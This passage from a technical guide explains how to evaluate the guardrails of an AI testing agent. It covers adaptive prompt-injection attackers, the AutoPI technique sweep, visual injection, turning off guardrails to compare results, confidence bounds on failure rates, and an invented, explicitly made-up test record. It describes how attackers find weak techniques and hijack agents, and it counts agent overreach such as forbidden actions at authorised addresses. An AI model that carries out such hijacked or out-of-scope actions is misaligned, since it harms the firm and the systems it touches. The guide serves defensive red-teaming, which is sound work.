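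*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) explains why an adaptive test can still miss a weakness if it keeps using the same few techniques. Suppose *R*(*c*) is the share of cases in which the agent resists the best attacks of type *c*. An attacker can choose the type, so the agent is only as robust as its lowest *R*(*c*). A test that covers only some types finds the lowest value among those types, which can't be lower than the true minimum and may be much higher.

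In Google's tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model resisted a general adapting attacker in 60% of cases after 150 attempts. When Google restricted the attacker to a single technique, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, but evidently hadn't explored it enough. In another study, a search that kept improving its successful attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that kept trying new ideas succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81.

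The attack system AutoPI tries all 34 techniques in a published classification. Against Qwen3.6-35B, more than 90% of them worked at least once, while none of the earlier attack systems succeeded with more than 65%. The comparison favours AutoPI because the score is based on the same list it works through. AutoPI also gives the attacker the user's task and a record of each attempt, which an outsider would rarely have. Damianakis and Psounis accept that their figures favour the attacker and don't estimate the risk in ordinary use.

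The shop's hijacking test should therefore report the number of attempts, what the attacker could see, and which types of attack worked at least once. The firm should add cases with false statements and altered replies, because tests built around planted instructions may omit them. If the agent looks at screenshots, the test should also include attacks through images. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives its attackers up to ten rounds of feedback and refines their pages separately for each defence. The firm should keep successful attack text confidential, since it may also work on the live agent.

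### Switching guardrails off

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a guardrail did anything. When Ma and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence at all, AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time. Any filter around that model would appear to stop nearly every attack, even one that did nothing. The test also needs a run without the guardrail for comparison.

Removing one guardrail at a time from the full set shows how much the others depend on it. If more attacks succeed when the firm switches off the judge, the judge was stopping some that nothing else stopped. If nothing changes, the guardrail may be useless, or another one may be stopping the same attacks. The shop's address rule and its network list both block the payment provider, so switching off either one alone should change very little. The firm has to switch off both at once to find out whether they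 work.

Each version also needs its own adaptive attack. An attacker who has spent fifty attempts learning to get past the filter may have text that is needlessly complicated without it. Reusing the old attacks would then understate how much the filter helped.

The same comparison shows how much each guardrail reduces the number of legitimate tests the agent completes. If the agent completes 84 of 100 legitimate tests without the judge and 79 with it, the firm can weigh the five lost tests against the violations that the judge prevents.

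### How many runs are enough

If the agent makes no mistake in *n* independent runs, the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the *p* for which

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 300 runs without a failure, the upper bound *p* on the failure rate is 0.99%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300, so the firm can claim a rate below about 1% but not a rate of zero. For *n* clean runs, *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so 30 clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 10%.

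Even a 1% chance of a violation per four-hour session may be too high. Five days contain 30 such sessions, and if the risk in each were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be 26%.

Repeated runs of the same task provide less information than runs of different tasks, because an agent that makes a mistake once will often repeat it. In ScopeBench, Opus had 180 scoped runs, six on each of 30 tasks. If the runs had been independent, the uncertainty around its 70.0% adherence would have been about seven points either way. Caldwell and colleagues grouped the runs by task and got a range of 57.2% to 81.7%, nearly twice as wide. The 180 runs therefore provided about as much information as 54 independent ones.

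If the shop's runs were related to the same degree, 300 clean runs on 30 tasks would count as only about 57 independent runs, enough to claim a failure rate below about 5%. Running new tasks provides more evidence than repeating old ones, though new tasks take longer to write. Small variations of one task don't count as new tasks.

These formulas suit overreach better than hijacking, because an attacker repeats whatever works instead of picking test cases at random. An average over many attacks can hide one that succeeds every time, so the record should list the success rate of the most successful attack as well as the average.

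### Repeating the tests after a change

A guardrail that works with one model may not work with another. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it let through 28.0% of adapting attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 4.6% on Gemini. A firm that moved from Gemini to GPT-4o-mini and repeated only the fixed attacks would miss the increase.

Policy changes need tests too, because even a wider permission can block legitimate calls, as with the password resets. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues warn that one successful run won't reveal this. In their experiment, replaying the calls confirmed every broken sequence. The shop can keep a recording of each kind of test its agent performs and replay them all after every policy change.

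The firm doesn't have to repeat everything each time:

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A rule in the policy | Replay; the tempting tasks that the rule affects |
| The judge's model or prompt | Replay; tempting tasks; adapting attacks |
| The agent's model | Tempting tasks; adapting attacks; legitimate tasks; removal tests |
| A new tool or sub-agent | Path check first, then everything else |
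| The harness or the network | Everything |

Old attacks are useful for checking that a repaired weakness hasn't come back, but once the firm starts tuning its guardrails against them, they become a less reliable test of how the guardrails handle new attacks. The firm should keep some tasks out of the tuning and generate new attacks for each major version.

### A test record for the shop's agent

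The record below is an invented example. All its figures are made up.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Testing agent, model version 7, harness version 14, policy version 9 |
| Claim 1 | At most 1% of sessions reach an unauthorised address |
| Claim 2 | At most 1% of sessions take a forbidden action at an authorised address |
| Claim 3 | An attacker with 50 attempts per goal achieves at most 5% of the goals |
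| Claim 4 | The agent completes at least 75 of 100 legitimate tests |
| Place | Isolated copy of the shop with a stand-in payment provider; outer network closed throughout |
| Operator misuse | Altered scope file and a former employee's account: both refused |
| Paths to tools | Nine checked; a sub-agent's request tool followed redirects without a new check; fixed and checked again |
| Replay | 80 bad runs, 74 stopped; 80 good runs, 76 completed without a denial |
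| Tempting tasks | 60 tasks, five sessions each |
| Adapting attacks | 40 goals; attacker sees the agent's replies but not the policy; new attacks for each configuration |
| Checking the results | Mechanical check and judge; an expert reviewed 50 flagged and 50 cleared sessions |
| Not tested | Attacks through images; attackers who know the policy |

The next table, also invented, gives the results with different guardrails switched off:

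| Configuration | Sessions that reached an unauthorised address, of 300 | Sessions with a forbidden action at an authorised address, of 300 | Attacker's goals achieved, of 40 | Legitimate tests completed, of 100 | Legitimate calls denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All guardrails on | 0 | 4 | 2 | 79 | 7.0% |
| Address rule off | 0 | 4 | 2 | 80 | 6.8% |
| Network list off | 0 | 5 | 3 | 79 | 7.0% |
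| Address rule and network list off | 52 | 5 | 17 | 81 | 6.8% |
| Judge off | 0 | 31 | 6 | 84 | 0.6% |
| All guardrails off | 58 | 36 | 29 | 86 | 0% |

| Claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unauthorised addresses | None in 300; true rate probably below 1% if the sessions are independent, or below 5% if all sessions on a task behave alike | Not yet shown |
| 2. Forbidden actions | 4 in 300, or 1.3%; the true rate could be 3% or more | Failed |
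| 3. Hijacking | 2 in 40, or 5%; the true rate could be about 15% | Not yet shown |
| 4. Legitimate work | 79 of 100 | Met in this set of tests |

In this example, the address rule and the network list each compensate for the other's failures, so the shop should keep both. The judge prevents most forbidden actions at authorised addresses but also causes most of the false denials. All four failures under claim 2 involved two pages that no rule mentioned.

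The firm therefore delays the engagement. It adds both pages to the policy, replays the good runs to check that the new rules don't block them, and repeats the tempting tasks and the adapting attacks. It also writes new tasks, because more sessions on the same sixty would add little evidence for claim 1.
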